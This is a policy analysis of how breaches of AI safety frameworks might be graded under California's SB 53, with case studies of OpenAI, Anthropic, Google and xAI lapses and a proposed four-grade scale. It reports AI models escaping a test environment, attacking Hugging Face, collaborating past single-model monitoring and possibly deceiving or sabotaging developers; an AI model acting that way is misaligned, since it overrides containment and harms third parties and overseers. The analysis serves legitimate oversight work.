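Under SB 53, the developer decides what its framework requires. The framework must address ten topics, including capability thresholds, outside evaluators and the security of unreleased models, but the law sets no standard for any of them. The developer can also change the framework if it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. A developer that expects to miss one of its own deadlines may be able to avoid a violation by moving the deadline first, which an airline cannot do with an inspection the FAA requires.

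### A penalty without a scale

Under the penalty clause, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer is liable if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a prohibited statement, fails to report an incident or fails to comply with its own framework. The penalty is "dependent upon the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the state's Attorney General can sue for it.

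The clause does not define severity or list factors for measuring it. A court could look at the danger the lapse created, how far it misled the state, how much assurance it removed or how much the developer was at fault, and these could lead to very different penalties. No agency has the job of grading the lapse first, the way NRC and FAA staff do. The Attorney General would have to argue for an amount in court without a penalty table to start from.

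The clause also doesn't specify how to count violations. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to publish a risk rating in each of four categories for every new model, then releases three models without any ratings. That could be one violation (a single decision to ignore the promise), three (one for each model) or 12 (one for each missing rating). The maximum penalty would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million.

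Under California's law, a false statement is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances. At the NRC, an honest mistake only lowers the grade of the violation. California's penalty clause has no such exception for a developer that fails to follow its framework, so an innocent lapse can still be a violation.

Legislators weakened the bill late in the process to address its opponents' concerns. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030, and added the exception for good-faith statements. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. As a result, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of any liable company's annual revenue. Whether a violation is graded moderate or severe may therefore affect a developer's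 reputation more than its finances.

One argument for leaving severity undefined is that a statutory table of AI violations could become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank report on state AI laws, defends mandatory transparency as a starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. But the FAA keeps its table in an order that it can revise without new legislation, and has done so many times. The Attorney General could similarly publish guidance on penalties, although it might not bind a court.

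### Severe incidents and severe violations

SB 53 is more specific about which incidents are serious enough to report. There are four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves), or alters or steals them, and this causes death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
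- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Three of the four categories require actual harm. Legislators narrowed some of them to incidents that cause harm, so a near miss may not count even if it could have caused serious harm. Only the deception category covers potential consequences, as the NRC's severity levels do.

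In July 2026, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, its AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI itself disclosed the attack. The following month, the company asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*). Under the proposal, developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information.

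### Enforcement so far

California does not appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53. On 16 November 2026, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, but mainly under older laws. He had announced a formal investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of that month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026).

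The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous without adequate safeguards or monitoring, misled the public about its precautions and failed to follow its own internal policies. It also alleges that the company obstructed the investigation by answering subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing.

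OpenAI responded that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'*). The company said it took the problem seriously and would keep working with the Attorney General's office.

The unfair competition law gives courts much more guidance on penalties than SB 53 does. Section 17206 of the Business and Professions Code tells courts to consider factors such as the seriousness of the misconduct, the number of violations, how long the misconduct lasted and whether it was wilful. The maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, so it would take 400 violations to reach the $1 million maximum for a single violation of SB 53. Still, a judgment in the OpenAI case could show how a California court weighs those factors for an AI developer, and the state could use the same reasoning in a later case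 under SB 53.

California also has few ways to discover violations. ARI, an advocacy group, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. The NRC, by contrast, has inspectors based at nuclear plants. If California learns mainly of lapses that outsiders can see, its first cases will probably concern missing documents rather than poor tests.

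California has passed laws to create a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems and a register of AI auditors. In November 2026, the state also recommended mandatory outside testing, baseline safety standards set by the state and power to order an emergency shutdown, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). State standards would make lapses at different companies easier to compare, because the companies would have broken the same rule. The recommendations that the governor's office highlighted do not include a scale for penalties.

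*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study, describes SB 53 as trusting companies to design their own safeguards while empowering the government to check their claims. It recommends strengthening the system for evaluating models and ensuring that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also identifies the amount of detail in frameworks as an important early choice. This choice affects enforcement because it is easier to catch a developer breaking a promise to run a particular test by a particular date than a promise to do only "appropriate" testing. If regulators punish every missed detail heavily, developers will have a reason to write vaguer frameworks.

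### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York and Illinois have passed similar laws built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports. New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, sets a maximum penalty of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Legislators had originally passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million, so New York made the same tenfold cut as California. The higher maximum for later violations gives repetition a definite role, which it lacks in SB 53. But the act doesn't distinguish a repeat of the same lapse from an unrelated violation. The NRC makes that distinction when it decides whether a violation is repetitive.

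The EU's AI Act allows much larger fines. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose AI model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit is the higher one for any provider with a turnover above €500 million. For a provider with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum fine is €600 million.

The Commission can impose these fines only if the provider acted intentionally or negligently. The grounds include breaking the Act's rules, giving the Commission misleading information and refusing it access to a model for evaluation. The last two resemble the NRC's regulatory process violations, because a provider can be fined for impeding oversight even if its model is not dangerous.

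| Law | Maximum penalty | Guidance on the amount |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Severity, undefined |
| California, unfair competition law | $2,500 per violation | Seriousness, number, persistence, duration, wilfulness and the defendant's finances |
| New York, RAISE Act | $1 million, or $3 million after a first violation | Higher maximum for later violations |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Nature, gravity and duration, with regard to proportionality and the provider's commitments |

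"Gravity" is no more precise than "severity", but the EU at least requires the Commission to consider duration separately. Article 99 of the Act has a longer list of factors for companies that break its other rules, including the harm done, the company's cooperation, its efforts to limit the damage and whether it reported the violation itself. Article 101 does not repeat this list for general-purpose models, so the Act gives the least detail on how to grade violations by the companies that build the most capable models.

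### How developers treat their own lapses

AI developers have detailed scales for how dangerous their models are, but not for how serious their own failures to follow the rules are. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, for example, classes dangerous capabilities as High or Critical. SB 53 requires developers' frameworks to address ten topics, but none of them concerns how a developer should grade or disclose a breach of its framework.

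In its October 2024 framework, Anthropic let staff report possible noncompliance anonymously and promised "appropriate and proportional" corrective action. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the framework, was to tell the board about "substantial" cases. In its April 2025 framework, OpenAI promised to investigate noncompliance and respond proportionally. Neither company published a scale for deciding what was substantial or proportional. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework graded capabilities and the security they required, but had no scale for lapses.

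To keep these promises, someone still has to grade lapses in private. An officer who tells the board only about substantial cases has to decide which cases are substantial. Without a published scale, outsiders cannot check that decision or compare it with another company's.

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to regularly review whether they have followed their frameworks, including any lapses and the reasons for them. Those reviews could eventually produce the kind of record a grading scheme needs, although the code does not require companies to rank the lapses.

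### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The first public dispute over compliance with SB 53 concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as having High capability in cybersecurity. OpenAI said in the model's safety report, the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), that it had no definitive evidence that the model reached the High threshold but could not rule it out.

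OpenAI put safeguards in place against users who might use the model for cyberattacks. The dispute was about safeguards against the model itself sabotaging research or escaping while OpenAI's own staff were using it. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI's framework required these safeguards for any model with High cyber capability, and that the company appeared to have released the model without them.

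OpenAI had already written in the system card that its framework's wording was "ambiguous", and that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said it would clarify this in future versions. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said it was confident it had complied with SB 53. It said proxy tests had not shown long-range autonomy and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this.

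Critics challenged both parts of OpenAI's position. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any ambiguity before the release. It also doubted that OpenAI could show the model lacked autonomy, because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had led global benchmarks for completing tasks independently.

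The system card contains evidence for both sides. OpenAI acknowledged having no robust tests for long-range autonomy. It had monitored internal use for five months and believed the results suggested a low propensity for misbehaviour. But the monitoring took place after the fact, and OpenAI said that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to be an adequate safeguard for internal use.

Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested how well GPT-5.3-Codex could sabotage other AI models when instructed to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, but it rarely acted deceptively in Apollo's other tests. The sabotage tasks were short and did not test whether the model could avoid detection under realistic monitoring.

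The Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Under the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI broke its framework even if the model was harmless, but under OpenAI's reading it did so only if the model had long-range autonomy, which the company had no robust way to measure.

### The missing Astra assessments

In September 2026, the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year, most recently with its GPT-6 Astra model. According to *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026), the allegation rested on a second document, the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI had published in May to comply with the law.

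In that framework, OpenAI committed to assess each new model in four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It would assign the model a tier from one to three in each category, and the tier would determine the safeguards. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. It published no tiers for any of them, and their system cards had no sections for the four categories.

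OpenAI said it was confident that it complied with SB 53. It described its older Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulatory requirements. It had published evaluations of these models under the older framework, including a Critical cybersecurity rating for Astra.

That reply is stronger for cybersecurity than for loss of control. The older framework had no loss-of-control assessment, according to the Midas Project, so OpenAI could not have met that commitment by doing the work under another name. OpenAI may have assessed the risk internally without publishing the result, but it did not say in its public reply whether it had.

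### Anthropic's late evaluation

Anthropic reported lapses in following its own safety framework in October 2024, more than a year before SB 53 took effect. When it announced a revised framework, it published the results of its first review of how well it had followed the old one. It had completed one set of evaluations three days late and had been unclear about where to record changes to its provisional tests. It also thought its models might have performed slightly better in some evaluations if it had used standard techniques.

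Anthropic itself judged that all these lapses posed minimal risk. It said it had used the three extra days to improve the evaluations, and that the results still showed its models were sufficiently far from the thresholds of concern. Outsiders would not have known about the delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it. No regulator was involved, and the framework was then voluntary.

### Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

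Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's capabilities and safety tests. It published one about three weeks later, and a fuller technical report after that. Google had promised the US government in 2023 to publish reports on significant new models, and had signed international safety commitments in Seoul in 2024.

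Google said the March release was "experimental". It told the news site TechCrunch that it had already tested the model for safety and would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. Critics replied that the public was already using the model, and that the first document was too sparse to show whether Google had kept its commitments. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the Seoul commitments, which the company denied.

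Both sides agreed that Google had published the report after people could use the model, but disagreed about when it was due. SB 53 now sets a clearer deadline by requiring a developer to publish its report before or when it deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" generally means making the model available to a third party for use, so calling a public release experimental would not by itself postpone the deadline.

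## Materiality tests for lapses under AI safety frameworks

Google's three-week delay in reporting on Gemini 2.5 Pro could be a formality or a serious breach, depending on what the grade is meant to measure. Five questions could serve as materiality tests:

1. Changed decision: if the developer had done the step properly and on time, would that probably have changed the release or its safeguards?
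2. Remaining barriers: was another reliable safeguard still in place?
3. Lost assurance: does the lapse leave people unable to tell whether the model is safe?
4. Fault: was the lapse a mistake, carelessness or a deliberate choice?
5. Reliance: would the misstatement or omission matter to a reasonable reader?

The first four tests adapt ideas from nuclear, drug and aviation regulation, and the fifth comes from US securities and fraud law. In California, the Attorney General would grade a lapse when asking for a penalty, and the judge would grade it when setting one.

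### Would the decision have changed?

The NRC grades false information by what it would have done had it known the truth. That standard suits a regulator that can order a plant to shut down. SB 53 gives California no power to approve or block a model, so graders would have to look at someone else's decision, most obviously the developer's decision about whether to release the model and with what safeguards. Asking what the developer's managers would really have done would reward recklessness, because a company that would have released the model whatever a safety test showed could truthfully say that skipping the test made no difference.

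Even a careful company faces this kind of pressure. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's framework, as saying that an earlier version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result.

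A better materiality test would be based on what the framework required, which is easiest to determine when the rule contains a number. In August 2025, xAI published a framework that barred it from deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had lied 71.9% of the time on that test. Applying the rule would have stopped the release, but xAI said the threshold did not apply to a model designed for coding. A grader would therefore first have to decide what the rule covered.

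OpenAI's framework has a similar problem. It is clear about what must follow from a Critical rating, but less clear about when a model qualifies for one. It commits the company to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capability until the company has specified adequate safeguards. After OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, several safety experts thought the models had reached that level (Nolan, 2026). Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, agreed on a "plain reading", but noted that the definition refers to unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and that the flaws used in the attack might not qualify.

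The word "probably" in the materiality test is also a problem because developers expect to pass most of their safety tests. Suppose one safety test in 20 leads to a delay or an extra safeguard. Skipping any particular one would then probably change nothing, so every skipped test would get a low grade. Yet a developer that skipped 20 would, on average, miss one that would have changed something. Asking whether a skipped test "could" have changed the decision would solve this problem but would cover almost every safety test. A compromise is to distinguish between several possible responses, as the NRC does, so that the grade depends on whether a skipped step would have stopped the release or only led to more testing.

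This test works well for a skipped or hidden result above a threshold. It gives little weight to a late report that would not have affected the release. Its defenders can reply that another test should cover late reports, because a late report does not make a model more dangerous.

### Was another safeguard in place?

Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex with protections that included safety training, automated monitoring, restricted access to advanced capabilities and enforcement against abusive users. According to OpenAI, the model in the cloud version also worked inside an isolated container, with network access off unless users turned it on. If one of these protections failed, another might still stop a customer from using the model for a cyberattack. A grader could treat the failure much as the NRC treats a broken valve that has a working backup.

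However, the dispute over this model was about a different danger, that it might deceive OpenAI or sabotage research while the company's own staff were using it. Checks on customers would do little about that, so graders should count only safeguards against the danger that the missing step was meant to address.

The safeguards also have to be independent. Suppose two safeguards each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are unrelated, both fail together 1% of the time:

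0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01

If two safeguards each fail 10% of the time and whatever defeats one always defeats the other, they fail together 10% of the time and the second adds nothing. A capable model could cause shared failures like this. In July, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown flaw to escape a locked-down test environment, so any other safeguard that relied on the isolation would have failed too. OpenAI staff later said the models had collaborated through message boards, according to Fortune (2026). Monitoring that looks at one model at a time could miss this kind of collaboration.

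Nuclear analysts can estimate how much a failed safeguard matters because they have an accepted model of how accidents happen. AI has no accepted counterpart to core damage frequency, but a scale with four grades arguably doesn't need a precise number, and the NRC uses judgement when its risk models are inadequate. A grader could ask whether the developer had another safeguard against the same danger and had tested it. The developer should have to produce the test results, since it knows far more than the grader about how well its safeguards work.

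The test doesn't cover dishonesty about a harmless model. Applying it also requires knowing what the model can do, which may be what a skipped evaluation would have shown.

### Does anyone still know whether the model is safe?

Drug regulators treat a missing record as serious when the record was the main evidence that a drug was safe. The same reasoning applies to a skipped AI assessment. If OpenAI never assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control, nobody could have known at the time of release whether that risk was acceptable, even if the model later behaved well.

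Even completed AI tests leave a lot unknown. OpenAI used three kinds of cybersecurity test on GPT-5.3-Codex and described the limits of each. The hacking puzzles covered only pre-scripted attacks, and the simulated networks had no active defenders. The third test covered only flaws in web applications, and technical problems meant that OpenAI ran just 34 of the test's 40 challenges. The model passed OpenAI's thresholds on all three, but the company still could not be sure that the model had High capability. If uncertainty alone makes a lapse serious, nearly every lapse is serious, and a developer that completes every test on time is not much better off.

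Graders can avoid this by comparing the evidence the developer had with the evidence it would have had without the lapse. Skipping one of three overlapping cyber tests would remove little evidence, while skipping the only assessment of loss of control would remove a lot.

Grading lapses by how much assurance is lost could give the lowest grades in the areas where safety testing is least developed, because a developer loses little assurance by skipping a weak test. The best reply is that a weak test may provide the only evidence available about a danger, and losing all of that evidence should count heavily, however poor it was.

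Patterns of lapses are harder to find at an AI developer than in a drug factory, where inspectors can look through hundreds of batch records. A developer may release only a few major models a year, so graders may have to infer a pattern from two or three omissions.

### Was it a mistake?

A grader who wants to punish deliberate breaches has to show that the developer knew what its framework required, which is difficult when the wording is unclear. OpenAI called its own rule on internal safeguards "ambiguous", but Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, concluded that it was not, according to Gallagher. Even a grader with complete records of the company's discussions might find only that its staff sincerely preferred the more convenient reading.

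Ambiguity is a weaker excuse for a developer than for an airline, because the developer wrote the rule. Courts often interpret an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and graders could do the same with a safety framework. They could also consider when the developer learned of the ambiguity. OpenAI discussed the unclear wording in the GPT-5.3-Codex system card, so it knew about the ambiguity by the day it released the model. The NRC might call releasing the model with that knowledge careless disregard. OpenAI can answer that its Safety Advisory Group first considered whether the model had long-range autonomy, but outsiders have not seen the documents that would show how thorough that review was.

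SB 53 provides some ways to obtain such evidence (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53*, 2025). It protects employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a violation. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. A developer that redacts a published document must keep the removed information for five years. But legislators removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, so some people who test models may not be covered.

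As in aviation, fault is better evidence of whether a developer will break its rules again than of how dangerous a lapse was. Supporters of the materiality test could therefore follow the FAA, which considers fault mainly when it sets the penalty.

### Would a reasonable reader care?

SB 53 bans false or misleading statements only if they are "materially" so. California courts have not yet interpreted that word in SB 53, but US courts have interpreted it for decades in other fields. Those decisions concern different laws, so a California judge could draw on them but would not have to follow them.

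The leading case on materiality in securities law is the U.S. Supreme Court's *TSC Industries, Inc. v. Northway, Inc.* (1976). National Industries had bought 34% of TSC, and the two companies asked TSC's shareholders to approve a sale of its assets to National. A shareholder sued, alleging that the companies had omitted facts about National's control of TSC and about whether the deal was a good one. The Court held that an omitted fact is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that reasonable shareholders would have given it weight in their vote. The shareholder doesn't have to prove that the fact would have changed anyone's vote.

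A lower court had used a weaker standard, under which a fact was material if a reasonable shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court rejected this because companies afraid of liability would bury shareholders in "an avalanche of trivial information". But it also said courts should resolve doubts in favour of the people the law protects, partly because the company controls what goes into the document. Both points apply to AI safety reports, which are already long and which developers write themselves.

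#### Events that may never happen

In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Basic, Inc. v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied three times that it was discussing a merger. It later agreed to one at $46 a share, and people who had sold their shares in the meantime sued. The Court held that the importance of merger talks depends on how likely the merger is and how much it would matter. Suppose the shares were trading at $20 and the talks had a 10% chance of producing a $46 offer. On average, the talks would add:

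0.10 × ($46 − $20) = $2.60

That is 13% of the share price, which most investors would want to know about even though the talks would probably fail.

This reasoning suits AI safety, where a lapse may matter because of a small chance of disaster. If a skipped test creates a 1 in 1,000 chance of $1 billion in damage, the expected damage is $1 million, the same as SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. If the chance is 1 in a million, the expected damage is $1,000. But nobody can reliably tell these probabilities apart for a new model. The Court also set no numerical threshold for materiality, so graders would have to choose their own.

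Inconclusive evidence can also be material. In *Matrixx Initiatives, Inc. v. Siracusano* (2011), a drug company had received reports that its cold remedy Zicam caused loss of smell, but argued that investors had no case because the reports were not statistically significant. The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed and again declined to adopt a fixed rule. An AI developer would have a similarly weak argument if it withheld a worrying test result only because the test was immature.

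#### Half-truths about compliance

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Universal Health Services, Inc. v. United States* (2016), usually called *Escobar*, is closer to SB 53 because it concerns companies that break rules without disclosing it. A Massachusetts mental health clinic billed a public insurance programme for treatment. Its billing codes implied that qualified staff had provided the treatment, but many of its staff were unlicensed. The Court held that such a bill can be a fraudulent half-truth if it describes the service but omits a material breach of the rules.

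The Court called the standard for materiality "demanding" and excluded minor breaches. The government can't make a requirement material just by labelling it a condition of payment. The government's behaviour matters more than the label. If it pays a bill in full while knowing about the breach, that is very strong evidence that the breach was not material.

A developer can tell the same kind of half-truth by listing a model's safeguards in a safety report and leaving out the one it failed to install. But evidence from government behaviour would be weaker in California. The state doesn't pay for models or approve them, so it makes no routine decision that would show what it considers important. If the Attorney General knew about a lapse and did nothing, that might only reflect a shortage of staff.

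#### What this means under SB 53

A court would first have to decide who the reasonable reader is. A shareholder reads a company's documents to decide how to vote, but the public has no vote on whether to release a model. The reader could be a state official deciding whether to investigate, or a business deciding whether to give the model access to its systems. A sensible choice would be anyone using the report to judge how well the developer manages catastrophic risk, since that is what the report is for.

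Under *Basic*, a false statement about an insignificant fact does not by itself break the law. Nuclear and drug regulators treat deliberate falsehoods much more strictly. A developer that finishes a test three days late violates SB 53, because the duty to follow its framework has no materiality requirement. If California follows *Basic*, lying about the date might not be a separate violation, because three days made no difference.

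The exception for honest statements applies only if the statement was both made in good faith and reasonable. Suppose a manager writes that the company has completed every evaluation, and believes it, but never asked the testing team. The statement was made in good faith but was probably not reasonable.

The reliance test catches misleading reports even when the model is safe, but it gives little weight to a dangerous lapse that the developer honestly discloses. One defense of the test is that disclosure lets customers and officials protect themselves, but this is less convincing when the danger is to people who never use the model.

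### Applying the tests to four cases

In the table, "high" means the test would support a serious grade if the developer broke its commitment. "Missing" marks facts outsiders would need.

| Test | GPT-5.3-Codex safeguards | No risk tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra | Anthropic's late evaluation | Google's late report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed decision | High if the framework required the safeguards, since OpenAI would have had to add them. Missing: an authoritative reading of the rule | Low for cyber risk, because OpenAI had already rated Astra Critical. Unknown for loss of control. Missing: any private assessment | Low. The results were well below the thresholds | Low, if Google had tested the model as it said. Missing: the results it had at release |
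| Remaining barriers | High. OpenAI did not consider its monitoring an adequate safeguard. Missing: details of other internal controls | Unknown for loss of control. Missing: which safeguards OpenAI had tested | Low. On Anthropic's account, the models did not yet need stronger safeguards | Unknown. Missing: the safeguards at release |
| Lost assurance | Moderate. OpenAI had proxy tests and expert opinion but no robust test of autonomy | High for loss of control, if nobody assessed it | Low. The evidence arrived three days late | Moderate. The public had no report for three weeks, but Google said it had tested the model |
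| Fault | Unproven. OpenAI knew the wording was unclear. Missing: its internal discussions | Unproven, though an oversight is less likely after several releases. Missing: who decided, and why | Unclear. Staff used the extra time to improve the tests, so the delay may have been deliberate. Missing: who approved it | Unproven. Google chose the timing but denied breaking its commitments |
| Reliance | Low to moderate. The system card disclosed the problem, but not in its introduction | High. The framework promised four tiers and the system cards had none | Low. Anthropic disclosed a delay that made no difference | High. People were using the model without a safety report |

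In the GPT-5.3-Codex case, OpenAI may have lacked an important safeguard, but it disclosed the issue in its report. Google told the public almost nothing for three weeks, although it may have tested its model properly. A grader concerned with danger would consider OpenAI's lapse worse, while one concerned with informing the public would probably choose Google's.

OpenAI's disclosure was not perfect. In the system card's introduction, the company described itself as "activating the associated safeguards" for a model with High cyber capability. According to Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, the group that made the complaint, OpenAI did not acknowledge until page 29 that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard. Courts applying US securities law consider the "total mix" of available information, so a court would probably take page 29 into account.

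Anthropic's delay gets a low grade on every test except possibly fault. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' published policies, reproduces the company's statement that it overran a three-month interval by three days. If staff knew the deadline and decided to miss it, the breach was intentional, although most people would consider improving the tests a good reason. A scheme that automatically raised the grade for intent would be too harsh here.

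The missing Astra assessments raise a more serious problem for the changed decision test, because graders can't say whether an assessment nobody carried out would have changed the release. The test therefore can't be applied in exactly the cases where the most assurance is lost. If "unknown" counted as "no", a developer would do better to skip a worrying test than to run it and get a bad result. Graders should therefore put the burden on the developer to show that the missing step would have made no difference. The Supreme Court's reason for resolving doubts against companies applies here too, because the developer controls the evidence.

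Later events can also mislead graders. In February, OpenAI argued that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy. In July, OpenAI models reportedly worked on their own for days while attacking Hugging Face, and Johnston told Nolan that these models clearly had long-range autonomy. But the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, so it is not evidence of what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier. It is more relevant to the newer models. If they had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, OpenAI's framework required the extra safeguards even as the company interprets it.

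### Published proposals

Nobody appears to have published a scale for grading breaches of AI safety frameworks. Existing schemes mostly grade incidents. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, notes that SB 53 and the EU's code of practice set different reporting deadlines depending on an incident's severity, while New York's RAISE Act sets a 72-hour deadline. These deadlines rank incidents by how quickly officials need to know about them, so they are of little help in grading a skipped test that has not yet led to an incident.

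Gallagher sorts developers' lapses by type, which is closer to what a grader needs. In her account, OpenAI and Google evaded their rules by interpreting them narrowly, xAI ignored its rule, and Anthropic changed its rules. She considers Anthropic's case the most important, though not the worst, because current laws can't address a developer that weakens its commitments before it would otherwise break them. This is a good reason to reform the law, but it helps little in judging how serious each lapse was. Her categories also assume that the Midas Project read the rules correctly.

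California still has to decide how to triage information about AI incidents. In their Carnegie study, Ziosi and colleagues list this among the early choices that will shape the state's approach for years. Officials who receive a report could use the same triage to grade lapses, considering both what happened and which commitments the developer had broken.

### An illustrative scale

The five tests could be combined into a scale with four grades: minor, moderate, serious and severe. The following is only a sketch.

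1. The grader asks whether doing the step properly would have changed the release or its safeguards under the framework's own rules. If not, the lapse starts as minor. If so, it starts as serious. If the evidence is missing, it starts as moderate.
2. If the lapse did not start as minor, the grader asks whether another tested safeguard covered the same danger. If none did, and there was a credible route to catastrophic harm, the grade rises by one.
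3. If a misstatement or omission would matter to a reasonable reader, the grade is at least moderate.
4. If somebody acted recklessly or deliberately, a moderate or serious grade rises by one. A minor grade stays the same.

The first step accounts for lost assurance by starting cases with missing evidence at moderate. This is a compromise, because starting them at minor would reward developers for not testing, while starting them at serious would put too many lapses in the top grades, given how immature AI tests are.

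Suppose a developer promises to test its models every three months and finishes one round three days late. The lapse is minor if the previous round showed that the models were far below every threshold, nothing important had changed since, and the developer publishes the correct dates. It stays minor even if a manager approved the delay. The grader should rely mainly on what the developer could have shown on the day the test was due, because a good result three days later might only be luck. If the developer had just made its models much more capable, the earlier results would be poor evidence and the lapse would start as moderate.

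Suppose a test shows that a model can give substantial help with making a biological weapon. The framework requires stricter safeguards for such a model, but managers leave the result out of the safety report and release the model with only the ordinary safeguards. Following the framework would have changed the release, so the lapse starts as serious. It becomes severe at the second step if the ordinary safeguards had never been tested against this danger. Otherwise, it becomes severe at the fourth step because the managers acted deliberately.

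The grade is less obvious if the developer hid the same test result but had already installed the stricter safeguards. Following the framework would not have changed the release, so the lapse starts as minor. It rises to moderate because readers would want to know about the result, and to serious because the concealment was deliberate. A drug regulator might find this too lenient, since one false record casts doubt on the others. But the top grade would put this developer level with one that hid the result without installing the stricter safeguards.

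On the known facts, and leaving fault aside, Anthropic's delay would be minor and Google's late report moderate. The missing tiers for GPT-5.6 and Astra would be at least moderate, and serious if OpenAI had no tested safeguard against loss of control. The GPT-5.3-Codex case could be anything from no violation to a severe one, depending mostly on how the grader reads one ambiguous sentence in OpenAI's framework. If the framework did require the extra safeguards, the grade would also depend on whether the model had a credible route to catastrophic harm.

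### Could developers earn low grades by writing vague rules?

The most serious objection to any such scale is that developers write the rules they are graded on. Because vague promises are hard to break, a company that promised only "appropriate" testing could have a better record than one that named its tests and deadlines, even if it tested less.

Developers already appear to be limiting their binding commitments. According to Gallagher, Anthropic published a separate framework for SB 53 shortly before the law took effect. It defined levels of risk but attached no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of that policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, dropped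 that commitment, according to Gallagher. Anthropic lists three further versions by the end of May.

A revision can be an improvement, and Anthropic's chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, argued that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead". But frequent changes make lapses harder to compare, because the same conduct might break one version and comply with the next. They can also harm people who relied on the old promise. The AI blogger thezvi wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people had made important decisions based on promises that the new version broke. That reliance would not make the change a violation if Anthropic followed the procedure for changing its policy.

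Vague wording in a framework can also contain an implicit materiality test. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026, it released an update to Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google told the Midas Project that its existing evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro applied, and later that it had also run additional ones. Most readers would call the increase material, but Google itself judged whether it was.

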